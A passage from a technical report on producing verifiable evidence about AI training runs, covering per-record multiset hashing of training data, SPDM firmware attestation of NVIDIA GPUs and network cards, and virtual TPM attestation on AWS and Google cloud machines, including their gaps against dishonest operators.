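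Atlas runs each stage in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX but does not attest the GPU. A developer could also declare false sources for its raw data and still get a correctly signed record of that data's hash. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log exposes undeclared inputs, but it can expose only those that pass through a stage Atlas monitors.

### Hashing records as the job reads them

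If the recorder hashes a whole dataset before training, the data may still change before the job reads it. Training programs make this harder to prevent because they read records in random order and often load them from disk only as needed.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, hash each record at the moment the job reads it. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every random order, so they use a multiset hash, whose result depends on the records but not on their order. For a dataset with records d₁ to dₙ, it is a product of numbers modulo a large prime *q*:

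MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

The function h turns each record, joined to its position in the dataset, into a number below *q*. The job multiplies these numbers together, and their order doesn't affect the product, so reading record 3 before record 1 gives the same value. If an attacker answers a request for record 1 with record 2, the job multiplies by h(d₂ ‖ 1) instead of h(d₁ ‖ 1), and the final value is wrong.

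The job must read every record exactly once to reach the expected value. This matters for large runs, because a run that stops partway through its dataset has no expected value to compare its result with. For jobs that read only part of a dataset, the researchers suggest checking each record against a Merkle tree. The multiset hash also does not record the order in which the job used the data, so anyone recomputing part of the run needs the random seed from the configuration as well.

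They measured the overhead on one H100 in confidential mode, comparing each task with the same task on the same protected machine without hashing. The following results are for datasets that stayed on disk:

| Task | Without hashing | With hashing | Overhead as a share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on BookCorpus | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
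| Calculating statistics on BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 37.6% |

Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, because the arithmetic uses a 2,048-bit prime. This adds little to GPT-2 training, which takes 43 milliseconds per record, but a lot to preprocessing, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A version based on elliptic curves roughly halved the hashing time in one test. If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once with an ordinary hash function, which reduces the overhead for GPT-2 to 0.014%.

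Judging by these figures, the method could work for a much larger run. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) in sequences of 8,192 tokens has about 1.8 billion records. At 2.4 milliseconds each, hashing them takes about 51 days on one processor core, or about 75 minutes if 1,000 hosts each use one core. The hosts could then multiply their partial results together. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that the hash allows this. They have not built a distributed version, and they leave open the problem of dishonest or compromised hosts.

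### What still works on an A100

The researchers require both a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode. They used the Tamarin Prover, a protocol-checking program, to show that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay the evidence. That analysis assumes the protected machine and its GPU behave correctly, and it excludes physical attacks.

Much of the record-keeping itself is ordinary software. A recorder on an A100 server could calculate the same hashes and extend the results into a PCR, with the following differences:

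| Part of the record | On a server with a TPM and an ordinary GPU | What a confidential environment adds |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes, linked records and a public log | Work, if the recorder is honest | Protects the recorder from the host's owner |
| Multiset hash of the data | Detects changes on the disk or storage server | Prevents the host from changing a record in memory after the hash |
| Signing key | Stays inside the TPM, but other software may be able to use it | Isolates the program that requests signatures |
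| Identity and firmware of the GPU | Absent from the job's PCR entries | A signed report from the GPU, linked to an encrypted connection |
| The GPU's computation | Rests on trust in the host and the GPU | Blocks interference from the host |

The A100 version is nearly as good against an outside intruder who has taken over a storage server, because the multiset hash exposes any altered records. But a rogue insider with root access to the training machine can change the copy of a record in memory after the recorder has hashed it. The operator can do the same on all 1,000 hosts, and every checkpoint, chain and quote would still match.

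## Firmware attestation of GPUs and network cards over SPDM

The entries in a job's register do not identify the GPUs that ran the job. The host's software, which supplies the TPM's entries, has little information about the server's devices because each is a small computer with its own processors and firmware. Gu and colleagues describe at least three microcontrollers in an H100. One starts first and checks the firmware of the next, another manages the GPU's resources, and a third handles security functions. NVIDIA builds its ConnectX network cards around embedded cores that run the main firmware, and some of its devices also have a separate security engine. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* notes that a server's BMC is so isolated from the host that it may have its own TPM.

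Some of a GPU's firmware sits in flash memory on the card, and the kernel driver sends the rest when it starts the GPU. An IMA policy that covers firmware files can record a hash of the part the driver sends. The log then shows what the host read from its disk, which may differ from what the GPU is running, and it omits the firmware in flash memory. An H100 rejects firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature but, as with Secure Boot, an outsider cannot tell which signed version is running.

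To check the firmware on a GPU or network card, a verifier needs evidence signed by the device itself. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines how to request this evidence. SPDM can also protect the connection to a discrete TPM. Servers contain devices and firmware from many suppliers. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components* sets out to address this problem, and its 2023 revision added a common profile for SPDM.

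### From version number to signed measurements

NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists the commands that its network devices support. They use version 1.1 of the protocol, although DMTF's *SPDM Specification* (2025) has reached version 1.4. An exchange runs as follows:

1. **GET_VERSION (0x84).** The requester asks which versions of SPDM the device supports.
2. **GET_CAPABILITIES (0xE1).** The device returns a set of flags. On NVIDIA's devices these show that it can supply certificates, respond to a challenge and sign its measurements.
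3. **NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS (0xE3).** The two sides settle on SHA-384 for hashing and on elliptic-curve signatures over the P-384 curve.
4. **GET_DIGESTS (0x81) and GET_CERTIFICATE (0x82).** The device sends a hash of its certificate chain and then, if the requester does not already have it, the chain itself.
5. **CHALLENGE (0x83).** The requester sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with the earlier messages. This proves that the device holds the private key for its certificate. It also exposes anyone who altered the negotiation on the way.
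6. **GET_MEASUREMENTS (0xE0).** The requester sends another nonce and gets back the measurements with a signature.

A busy device can ask for more time, and the requester then collects the result with RESPOND_IF_READY (0xFF).

SPDM measurements are easier to read than a TPM quote because the device returns each one separately under a numbered index. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* defines the indexes for its newest network card, and the table lists the main ones. CoRIM files, which hold the values NVIDIA expects, include most of them.

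| Index | Content | In the CoRIM file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hash of the security controller's firmware | Yes |
| 11 | Hash of the main network firmware | Yes |
| 3–6 | Hashes of configuration set by the server's manufacturer and by NVIDIA | Yes |
| 7–10 | Firmware version and security version numbers | Yes |
| 12–13 | Hashes of the hardware configuration | No |
| 14 | Status of debug tokens | Yes, with every bit clear |
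| 17 | Identifier of the card's model | Yes |
| 50 | Debug token details, including the card's unique identifier | No |

Index 14 records the use of debug tokens, which makes it useful against a rogue insider. A debug token unlocks functions that NVIDIA normally restricts, such as running debug firmware. For each type of token, the card keeps two bits. One shows whether a token is in use now, and the other shows whether one has been applied since the last reset. If an engineer loads debug firmware and removes it before the next check, the second bit stays set unless they also reset the card.

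None of the indexes describes the traffic that passed through the card.

The signing key depends on the firmware. Chips that use a scheme called DICE, including those built around the open-source root of trust Caliptra, derive keys from a secret fixed in hardware and a hash of their firmware. Gu and colleagues describe a similar process on the H100, in which the GPU mixes its secret with firmware measurements to produce an attestation key, and a permanent identity key signs the certificate for it. Changing the firmware changes the attestation key, so modified firmware cannot sign as the approved version. On the ConnectX-9, indexes 15 and 16 repeat the firmware hashes in the card's certificates, so a verifier can check one against the other.

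### Sending the request through the BMC

The verifier rarely has a direct connection to the device. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes the usual route for BlueField cards, NVIDIA's DPUs, which have no TPM. Each card has its own BMC. The client sends requests to the BMC over Redfish, a web interface for managing servers, and the BMC passes them to the device as SPDM messages over an internal management link called MCTP.

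The client requests a list of components that can attest. A BlueField card has two: an internal root of trust, which holds measurements of the card's Arm processor and network parts, and an external root of trust, a separate security chip that covers the card's BMC. The client downloads the certificate chain for one of these, then posts a request with a 32-byte nonce and the indexes of the measurements to return. The BMC replies with a task number. The client checks the task until it finishes, then downloads the signed measurements. The BMC records each request in its event log.

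The BMC cannot forge the measurements, because the device signs them along with the nonce. It can refuse the request, and a compromised BMC can forward the request to another card. NVIDIA's sample commands log in to the BMC as root, and few operators would give an outsider that access, so in practice the outsider would send the operator a nonce and receive the signed result.

### Reference values in CoRIM files

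NVIDIA removes much of the need to take reference values for its network devices from the operator. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company vouches for the devices and publishes their expected measurements. Each firmware release has its own file of measurements in the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

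The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* takes apart the file for release 28.39.4082 of the ConnectX-7 firmware, which anyone can download from NVIDIA's public service. It contains five measurements, a version number and four SHA-512 hashes. NVIDIA signs the file, and the file gives the address and hash of the signing certificate, which is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039. To check a card, a verifier does the following:

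1. It downloads the certificate, compares its hash with the one in the file and follows the chain up to NVIDIA's root certificate, as NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* sets out.
2. It checks the signature on the CoRIM file.
3. It compares each measurement from the card with the value under the same index.

If 1,000 servers each have eight ConnectX-7 cards of one model, and the cards run two firmware releases between them, two files cover all 8,000 cards.

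The CoRIM format was still a draft in March 2026, when the IETF published *CoRIM* (2026), and NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says that the company's files, which follow an earlier draft, may change. The reference values in the ConnectX-7 file identify only the vendor, so a verifier has to infer the product from the file's identifier. In April 2025 the ConnectX-7 was the only product on the service with a CoRIM file. NVIDIA published the reference values for its GPUs and switches in an older format, SWID.

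A match shows that the card runs a firmware release that NVIDIA signed. The source code is closed, so the outsider has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does. The match still makes a claim about training more credible, because NVIDIA is a different company from most operators.

### Which network devices support it

None of this requires a confidential computing mode. The list of supported parts has grown quickly. Version 2.0 of NVIDIA's guide (NVIDIA, 2025) listed two, and version 4.0 of NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025) listed the same two. Its current edition lists six.

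| Version of the guide | Supported parts |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (January 2025) | ConnectX-7, BlueField-3 |
| 4.0 (2025) | ConnectX-7, BlueField-3 |
| 5.0 | Adds ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and the NVLink 6 switch chip |
| 6.0 | Adds external roots of trust |

Older clusters gain little from this. Many A100 servers came with ConnectX-6 cards, which do not appear in any of these versions.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands*, part of the manual for its NVLink switches, includes sample output that lists external roots of trust for the BMC, the processor, a programmable chip and each of two switch chips. A verifier can therefore request evidence about the switch chips, which the switch tray's TPM does not cover. If the switch chips run approved firmware, it is less likely that a switch altered the gradients passing through it.

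### GPUs outside confidential mode

Until recently, few NVIDIA GPUs supported SPDM and attestation. In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a reply described support as "effectively just Hopper". An earlier feature, Ampere Protected Memory, had used SPDM, but only as a proof of concept. NVIDIA staff also wrote on the forum that attestation was only for confidential computing systems, though this might change.

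NVIDIA now has a way to collect attestation evidence from newer GPUs while confidential mode is off. Its *Introduction* to Corelib describes a library that runs on the host and communicates with the GPU's firmware over SPDM. The library returns a signed report of firmware measurements, bound to a nonce, along with the GPU's certificates. The *Introduction* lists only Blackwell as a supported architecture. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, its attestation tool could take GPU evidence only from a saved file or from NVML, the management library that NVIDIA uses for this purpose in confidential mode.

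NVIDIA has built a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, on the same software. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), and is free to owners of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. An open-source agent on each server collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA's verifier, which compares it with published reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports monitoring on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

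| GPU with confidential mode off | Firmware attestation |
|---|---|
| V100 | None |
| A100 | None in normal use |
| H100 and H200 | Monitoring by Fleet Intelligence, without attestation |
| Blackwell | Corelib and Fleet Intelligence |
| Vera Rubin | Fleet Intelligence |

A developer with Blackwell GPUs can therefore offer an outsider signed evidence about the GPUs' firmware without the slowdown of confidential mode. The outsider should send the operator a nonce rather than rely on a Fleet Intelligence report that the operator has downloaded and passed on, because the operator could edit the report. The operator then runs NVIDIA's tool with that nonce and returns the evidence as a file. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the tool says that it can verify evidence from a file.

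Each GPU has a unique certificate, so a verifier can detect replacements that the boot record can miss. If the verifier collects reports from all 8,000 GPUs in a 1,000-server cluster at the start of a run and again each day, a replacement shows up as a new certificate, even if it is the same model. The reports cover only the GPUs that the operator chose to present, so they cannot show that no others contributed to the run.

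There seems to be no comparable public guide for AMD's Instinct accelerators. The closest match is Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, which covers AMD's Alveo accelerator cards. It lists five supported commands, including GET_MEASUREMENTS, but none of them retrieves a certificate or issues a challenge. Without a certificate, an outsider cannot link measurements to a genuine card. Instinct chips may support more than AMD has published, so a verifier would have to ask the company.

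### The modified driver that passed

The reference values for an NVIDIA GPU come in two sets, one for the VBIOS (the firmware in flash memory) and one for the "driver". In 2025 a developer studying attestation on Hopper GPUs compiled and loaded a modified version of one of NVIDIA's kernel modules, which are the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, and the GPU still passed verification. The developer had assumed that the "driver" values were hashes of these modules.

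The reply to the developer's question, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the "Driver" label refers to the driver package, which includes firmware that the kernel module loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures this firmware, the VBIOS and its hardware fuse settings, and signs the result. It does not measure the kernel module, which runs on the host's processor.

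The kernel module controls the GPU's work. A modified module could copy weights out of GPU memory or replace the gradients on their way back to the training program, and the GPU's report would still match NVIDIA's reference values. The developer concluded that the module needs its own check on the host, for example through IMA or dm-verity. On a server without a confidential virtual machine, the TPM has to anchor that check. A verifier therefore needs both the host's evidence for the kernel module and the GPU's evidence for the firmware.

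The GPU can also only partly protect its certificates from a dishonest driver. The driver supplies three of the five certificates in an H100's chain. Gu and colleagues explain that the verifier therefore discards the root certificate the driver supplies and uses its own copy.

### Tying a device to a host and a job

A valid TPM quote from server A and a valid report from GPU G do not show that G is installed in A, because neither signature covers both the server and the GPU. G could be in another building while server A trains on eight GPUs with altered firmware.

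Sending the same nonce to the TPM and the GPU does little to show that they are in the same server. It proves that both signed after the verifier chose the nonce, but the operator can still forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report with the server's TPM quote.

A better method is to make each signature cover the other evidence. The recorder that logs the job could proceed as follows:

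1. It extends the hash of the job's manifest into the job's register and requests a quote, Q₁, with the verifier's nonce.
2. It computes n = H(Q₁) and uses this as the nonce for the GPU's report, R. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, the size of the nonce in NVIDIA's Redfish interface.
3. It extends H(R) into the job's register and requests a second quote, Q₂.

The GPU's signature now covers a hash of the server's boot state and the job's manifest, and the second quote covers the GPU's report. The verifier knows that the GPU signed the report between the first and second quotes and that somebody requested it for this job, so an operator can no longer attach an old report to a new run.

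The method still does not show that G was in server A. For that, the recorder must accept reports only from GPUs attached to its own server. But the recorder reaches the GPU through the host's software, and an administrator who has modified that software can supply a report from a GPU elsewhere.

The server's platform firmware is better placed to collect the cards' measurements because it runs before any operating system. If it collected their internal firmware measurements for PCR 2 over SPDM, along with their certificates, the host's quote would identify the devices present at boot. An administrator could not falsify this record from the operating system. The record would be incomplete for a GPU because the kernel driver loads part of the firmware later.

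An encrypted session offers a stronger link, but only for the data sent through it. SPDM lets the two sides agree on secret keys while the device proves its identity, so later messages under those keys must come from the same device. In confidential mode, the driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from one session and use them to protect commands, memory transfers and results, so the GPU that receives the work is the one that proved its identity. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes how a verifier can combine the GPU's evidence with evidence from the processor, again for a confidential virtual machine.

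Corelib also opens a secure SPDM session with the GPU outside confidential mode, but uses it to collect evidence. Training data and gradients still travel unencrypted over the ordinary path. An operator could therefore keep that GPU connected for the sessions and run the training on other hardware. For network devices, NVIDIA offers support for the encrypted-session standards only on request, according to its *Secure Messages using SPDM* (2025).

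Even if the verifier knew that G was in server A and did the training, the report would cover only G's firmware. In the forged-gradient attack that Ge and colleagues describe, the dishonest trainer runs a different program on an ordinary GPU, so the GPU's firmware measurements stay the same. Firmware attestation therefore supports only a small part of claim 6, that the accelerators computed what the software told them to compute. It can rule out a counterfeit GPU or unapproved firmware, which helps against an intruder who has hidden malicious code in a device, where reinstalling the operating system would not remove it.

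## Virtual TPMs on rented accelerator machines, including Trainium

A developer that rents accelerators usually gets a virtual machine with a virtual TPM (vTPM). Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its vTPM NitroTPM. According to AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*, NitroTPM follows the same standard as a physical TPM chip but is part of the Nitro System, the hardware and software that AWS uses to run its virtual machines (EC2 instances).

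### The provider's word about its tenant

The cloud provider's software keeps a vTPM's registers and signs their values with the provider's key. The tenant cannot forge these values because it has neither the key nor access to the software, but the provider could sign any values it liked. A verifier therefore has to trust the provider about what its tenant booted, whereas a discrete TPM keeps the registers in a chip whose manufacturer usually has no stake in the training claim.

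AWS places the root of trust in its Nitro System and certifies the signing keys through its own certificate authority (AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*). In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits tells users of Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments within an instance, to assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly and not maliciously. Anyone who relies on NitroTPM has to assume the same.

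Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, offer a scale for how much a customer can check. They studied confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, where the processor's manufacturer signs part of the evidence. Even there, they found that customers must trust the provider to deploy secure software and report attestation data truthfully. Each level of their scale builds on the ones below it:

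| Level | What the verifier can check | NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Processor manufacturer's signed report that the machine is isolated | No, AWS signs |
| AL2 | The virtual machine's firmware | No, the registers hold constants |
| AL3 | Kernel, initial RAM disk and command line | Yes |
| AL4 | Operating system and applications | Yes, if the image is built for it |

NitroTPM measures the software in the upper two levels but lacks the independent signature at the bottom level. A verifier with only a NitroTPM document remains at AL0 (no attestation) on this scale, although it has a detailed account of the software if it trusts AWS.

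### From image description to reference values

AWS launched EC2 instance attestation on 23 September 2025, including for instances with AI chips and GPUs (AWS, 2025). Customers could already build an instance that their own administrators could not log in to, but they could not verify that a running instance had that configuration.

Nitro Enclaves already had attestation, but an enclave has no access to GPUs. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, William Yap, a product manager at AWS, explained that an enclave with more and more features would start to look like an ordinary instance. AWS therefore brought the enclave's form of attestation to ordinary instances:

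1. The tenant writes a description of the operating system, software and kernel settings. An open-source tool, KIWI NG, turns this into an Attestable AMI, a disk image with a hash that represents all its contents.
2. During the build, the program `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute` reads the image's unified kernel image and calculates the PCR values that it should produce.
3. The tenant launches an instance from the image with NitroTPM enabled.
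4. A program on the instance, `nitro-tpm-attest`, requests an Attestation Document, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs.
5. A verifier checks the signature and compares the PCR values with the calculated ones.

An outsider that has the image can do step 2 itself.

Renting also simplifies the reference values. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that AWS controls the earliest boot code and keeps PCRs 0 and 1 constant so that it can update that code safely. A thousand instances launched from one image can therefore share one set of expected values, whereas the earlier example of 1,000 owned servers needed 24 sets. But the verifier gets no record of the firmware, so changing the firmware does not change the attestation document.

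### PCRs 4, 7 and 12

Three registers identify the image:

| Register | What it covers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 4 | The boot program: kernel, initial RAM disk and built-in command line | Calculated from the image |
| PCR 7 | The Secure Boot policy, including accepted certificates | Calculated from the image |
| PCR 12 | Any command line passed to the boot program from outside | All zeros |

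The built-in command line contains the dm-verity root hash, so PCR 4 covers the whole system as long as PCR 12 shows that nobody added options from outside. When Secure Boot is off, someone who can change the instance's stored firmware settings could add an option that turns off the disk check without changing PCR 4.

AWS's own tool originally left this gap open. OSV's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025) reports that versions before 1.1.0 did not include PCR 12 in their output. The advisory appeared on 5 December 2025, about ten weeks after the launch. If a tenant wrote a policy from the old output and included neither PCR 12 nor a check that Secure Boot was on, the policy would have accepted an altered system. The "account operator" in the advisory's title is the tenant's own administrator, the person a verifier of training claims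 has to worry about.

Tenants that update their images often can use PCR 7 instead. If a tenant makes its own certificate the only one the firmware accepts, one policy covers every image the tenant signs, including old ones, until the tenant changes the certificate. A training record needs PCRs 4 and 12, because a developer that holds the signing key could sign a different image for each audience without changing PCR 7.

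### The signed document and the release of keys

An Attestation Document contains the PCR values, the time, an identifier for the hypervisor module and the certificates needed to check the signature. The program that requests it can add a public key, a nonce and other data, each up to 1,024 bytes. The recorder from the earlier design for logging jobs could put the hash of its manifest in the field for other data, or extend a job register with it, since the document includes that register too. AWS's signature would cover the hash in either case, but would not show that the manifest is accurate.

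The time in a NitroTPM document is more useful than a TPM chip's clock, which the owner can change. Trail of Bits notes that in Nitro Enclaves the hypervisor supplies the timestamp, and that users should check it as well as the nonce. If a developer archived NitroTPM documents during a run, a reader a year later would have dates from AWS rather than from the developer. The certificates may have expired by then, so the reader would have to check that they were valid on the document's date. AWS also instructs verifiers to disable certificate revocation lists, so they would not learn of a compromised key from those lists.

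The verifier can be a person with a script or AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which holds encryption keys and enforces the owner's conditions on their use. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the instance sends KMS a request with its Attestation Document, and KMS compares the PCR values with those in the key's policy. If they match, KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the document. KMS does not use the nonce, so someone could resend an old document, but only the holder of the matching private key could read the reply.

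Tying a decryption key to PCR values can produce better evidence about data than a hash supplied by the developer. Suppose a hospital encrypts a dataset and keeps the key in its own AWS account, with a policy that requires the approved values of PCRs 4 and 12. The developer can then decrypt the data only from an instance that booted the approved image. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, includes the PCR values in its entries for these key requests (AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*), so the hospital has its own record of when an approved instance requested the key. The record does not prove that the job trained on the data, and it would be much weaker evidence if the developer owned the key, since the developer could change the policy.

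### A job that starts five hours after boot

NitroTPM shares the main limitation of measured boot on an owned server, as AWS's *Attestable AMIs* acknowledges: "An instance's measurements are based on its initial boot state."

Suppose an instance boots the approved image at 09:00. An administrator logs in at 11:00 and adds a modified training library, which the job uses when it starts at 14:00. A document requested at 14:01 has a new nonce and the correct time, but PCRs 4, 7 and 12 still hold the values from the boot.

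A restart may not expose the change either. AWS recommends a read-only root file system, in which anything written after boot stays in memory and disappears at the next restart, because a lasting change would alter the measurements and the instance could no longer get its keys from KMS. In the example, a restart removes the modified library, and with it the traces of what the administrator did, so the next document matches again.

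AWS writes that attestation can prove that only trusted software is running on an instance. This holds only if the image prevents anyone from adding software after boot. For such an image, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says to remove all interactive access, include only trusted code, block unwanted network traffic, make storage read-only and restrict access to logged and authorised requests. Yap added that the program that accepts remote logins should be left out of the image, not just switched off.

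A verifier can examine the image for these properties. The advice is harder to follow for training than for a small service that answers queries, because a training job has to exchange gradients with other machines, read large datasets and write checkpoints. Each of these connections is a possible route for unmeasured code or data. The five-hour gap matters much less if the training code is in the image, starts automatically and accepts no code from outside. But if an engineer connects and starts the job by hand, the boot measurements provide almost no evidence about the program that ran.

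### Evidence about a Trainium machine

Trainium is AWS's own family of AI chips. Whether a tenant can attest even the host depends on the generation. The table applies AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, as the list stood in July 2026, to the main training instances:

| Accelerator | Instances | On AWS's list for NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | P4 | No |
| H100 and H200 | P5, P5e, P5en | Yes |
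| Blackwell | P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200 | Yes |
| First-generation Trainium | Trn1 | No |
| Trainium2 | Trn2, Trn2u | Yes |
| Trainium3 | Trn3 | No |

At the 2025 conference, Yap's co-presenter said that AWS supported attestation on all its instance types, but the list contradicts this. A tenant with Trainium3 apparently cannot obtain a NitroTPM document.

On a Trainium2 instance, the document can cover the kernel, the driver and everything else in the image. This can include AWS's Neuron software, whose compiler translates a PyTorch or JAX model into a program for the chip. The boot measurements do not cover programs compiled during the job.

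AWS has published nothing to indicate that Trainium chips produce attestation evidence themselves. Yap said that the GPU or AI chip lies within the instance's protected boundary and that NitroTPM measures everything about the instance at launch. However, the registers record less than that, and the Attestation Document format has no field for an accelerator's identity or firmware. *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* and the AWS product page *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* describe the newer chip's speed, memory and connections but mention no device certificate, firmware measurement or signed report. NVIDIA, by comparison, offers signed firmware reports for Blackwell even with confidential mode off.

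In April 2024, AWS announced plans to let customers decrypt sensitive data and load it into an accelerator while keeping it from their own administrators. The plans included attestation of the application that processed the data. AWS named Trainium2 and Blackwell as the first chips to support this encrypted flow and said both offered secure communication between devices. Encrypting those links would protect data in transit, but an outsider would still need a signature from the chip to know which chip had done the work.

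The lack of evidence about the chip matters less if the possible cheater is a tenant than if it is AWS. A developer that owns its servers can replace a GPU or connect other hardware, but a tenant cannot open AWS's servers, and AWS decides which accelerators an instance can reach. To forge gradients in the way Ge and colleagues describe, the tenant would have to change the software that sends work to the chip. A well-built image makes that difficult for the tenant, but AWS does not face the same obstacle.

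The larger Trainium3 configuration connects 144 chips across 36 servers through AWS's NeuronSwitch chips. If AWS added NitroTPM with one attestation document per server, a verifier would need 36 documents to cover the hosts, and none would describe the switches that carry the gradients.

### AWS's case that its staff have no access

AWS maintains that no employee can log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory or reach data that customers send to an accelerator. It bases this claim partly on the system's design, in which separate Nitro Cards handle networking, storage and management, leaving a small hypervisor to divide up the processor and memory. The hypervisor has no shell for remote login. Staff manage hosts through a limited set of authenticated and logged commands, none of which can reach customer data. AWS has also made the restriction a contractual promise in its service terms.

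The hosts have their own boot checks, which tenants do not see. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that a TPM locks some of the keys a host needs to finish booting. If the host's software has changed unexpectedly, the keys stay locked and AWS removes the host from service.

The main outside support is a review by the consultancy NCC Group, which AWS hired in late 2022. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes its conclusion that the design had "no gaps" that would compromise AWS's security claims. NCC Group examined seven claims, including that no AWS employee can deploy code directly onto a host. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims about Nitro's management interfaces, and includes the usual disclaimer that NCC Group's services do not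 guarantee a system's security. The review predates EC2 instance attestation by more than two years, so it provides no assurance about the Attestation Document.

AWS has since added mathematical proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small hypervisor component that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, and by 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000. They proved that the component behaves as specified, hides a virtual machine's private state from unauthorised observers, and prevents operations on one virtual machine from changing another's private state.

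In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was available on all instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. They cover the core operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, but they do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, and accelerators are usually attached to servers as PCI devices. AWS uses Graviton processors as hosts for Trainium but has not said that any Trainium instance uses Graviton5, so it is unclear whether the proofs apply to Trainium at all.

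A sceptical outsider still has to trust AWS on several points:

- The host runs the hypervisor that AWS describes. The Attestation Document contains no measurement of it.
- NitroTPM records what the instance sends and nothing else. The proofs concern isolation between virtual machines, not the accuracy of the vTPM.
- AWS's signing key signs only genuine documents.
- The accelerator is the advertised chip and runs unaltered firmware.

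Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Inspection would help an outsider judge the design, but it would not show which version a particular host was running.

The restrictions on access make it hard for a rogue AWS employee to read or change a tenant's job, but AWS as a company writes the hypervisor, approves its updates and controls the signing keys. In his slides for a 2026 conference, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS vice president Matt Wilson acknowledges that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

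### Google's Shielded VMs and the GPU driver

Google's Shielded VMs similarly use a vTPM as the root of trust. Google's virtualisation software and Titan security chips protect the vTPM, and measured boot records the boot components in it. Secure Boot is available at no extra charge but is off by default.

Turning it on causes a problem for machines with GPUs. Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025), in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*, explain that GPU drivers are usually not part of the official Linux distributions. If a tenant installs one by hand, it lacks an accepted signature and the system refuses to load it. Google's solution has five steps, which a script can complete in up to 30 minutes:

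1. The tenant generates its own certificate.
2. It starts a new virtual machine with Secure Boot off.
3. It installs the driver and signs it.
4. It makes a disk image from this machine and adds its certificate to the trusted list.
5. It launches GPU machines from the image with Secure Boot on.

This protects the tenant from an intruder who tries to load a malicious driver without the signing key. It gives an outsider little assurance about the tenant, who can sign a modified driver with that key. The test on Hopper GPUs showed that a modified kernel module can pass NVIDIA's attestation, so the verifier needs the driver's exact hash from the host. Google's five steps do not provide that hash, so the verifier would also need IMA or a dm-verity image.

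An Attestable AMI avoids this difficulty because the driver is part of the measured disk image. PCRs 4 and 12 identify the driver whether or not it is signed.

### Neutral landlords and interested ones

A vTPM is most useful when a developer makes the claim and an unrelated provider hosts the machines, because the developer cannot open the server, replace the TPM or sign a false quote. This makes it better than a discrete TPM in a building the developer controls as evidence that an identified machine booted an approved image and had the approved code available. AICert relied on this arrangement, using machines rented from Azure. The provider could also help check the compute total, because it bills for every instance and knows how many accelerators a customer rented, but its records would not cover machines elsewhere.

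A provider is less neutral if it owns shares in the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue. A false attestation would still put its reputation with its other customers at risk, but a regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence than the provider's signature.

The evidence is weakest when the provider trains the model itself. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the AWS software that runs models for Amazon Bedrock, where NitroTPM measurements already support the promise that no AWS employee can see customers' prompts. AWS builds the image, hosts the vTPM and signs the attestation document. This can protect customers by restraining individual employees. But if AWS used the same arrangement to support a claim about a model it had trained, an outsider who doubted the claim would have the same reason to doubt the signature.

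## Google TPUs and chips built around Caliptra

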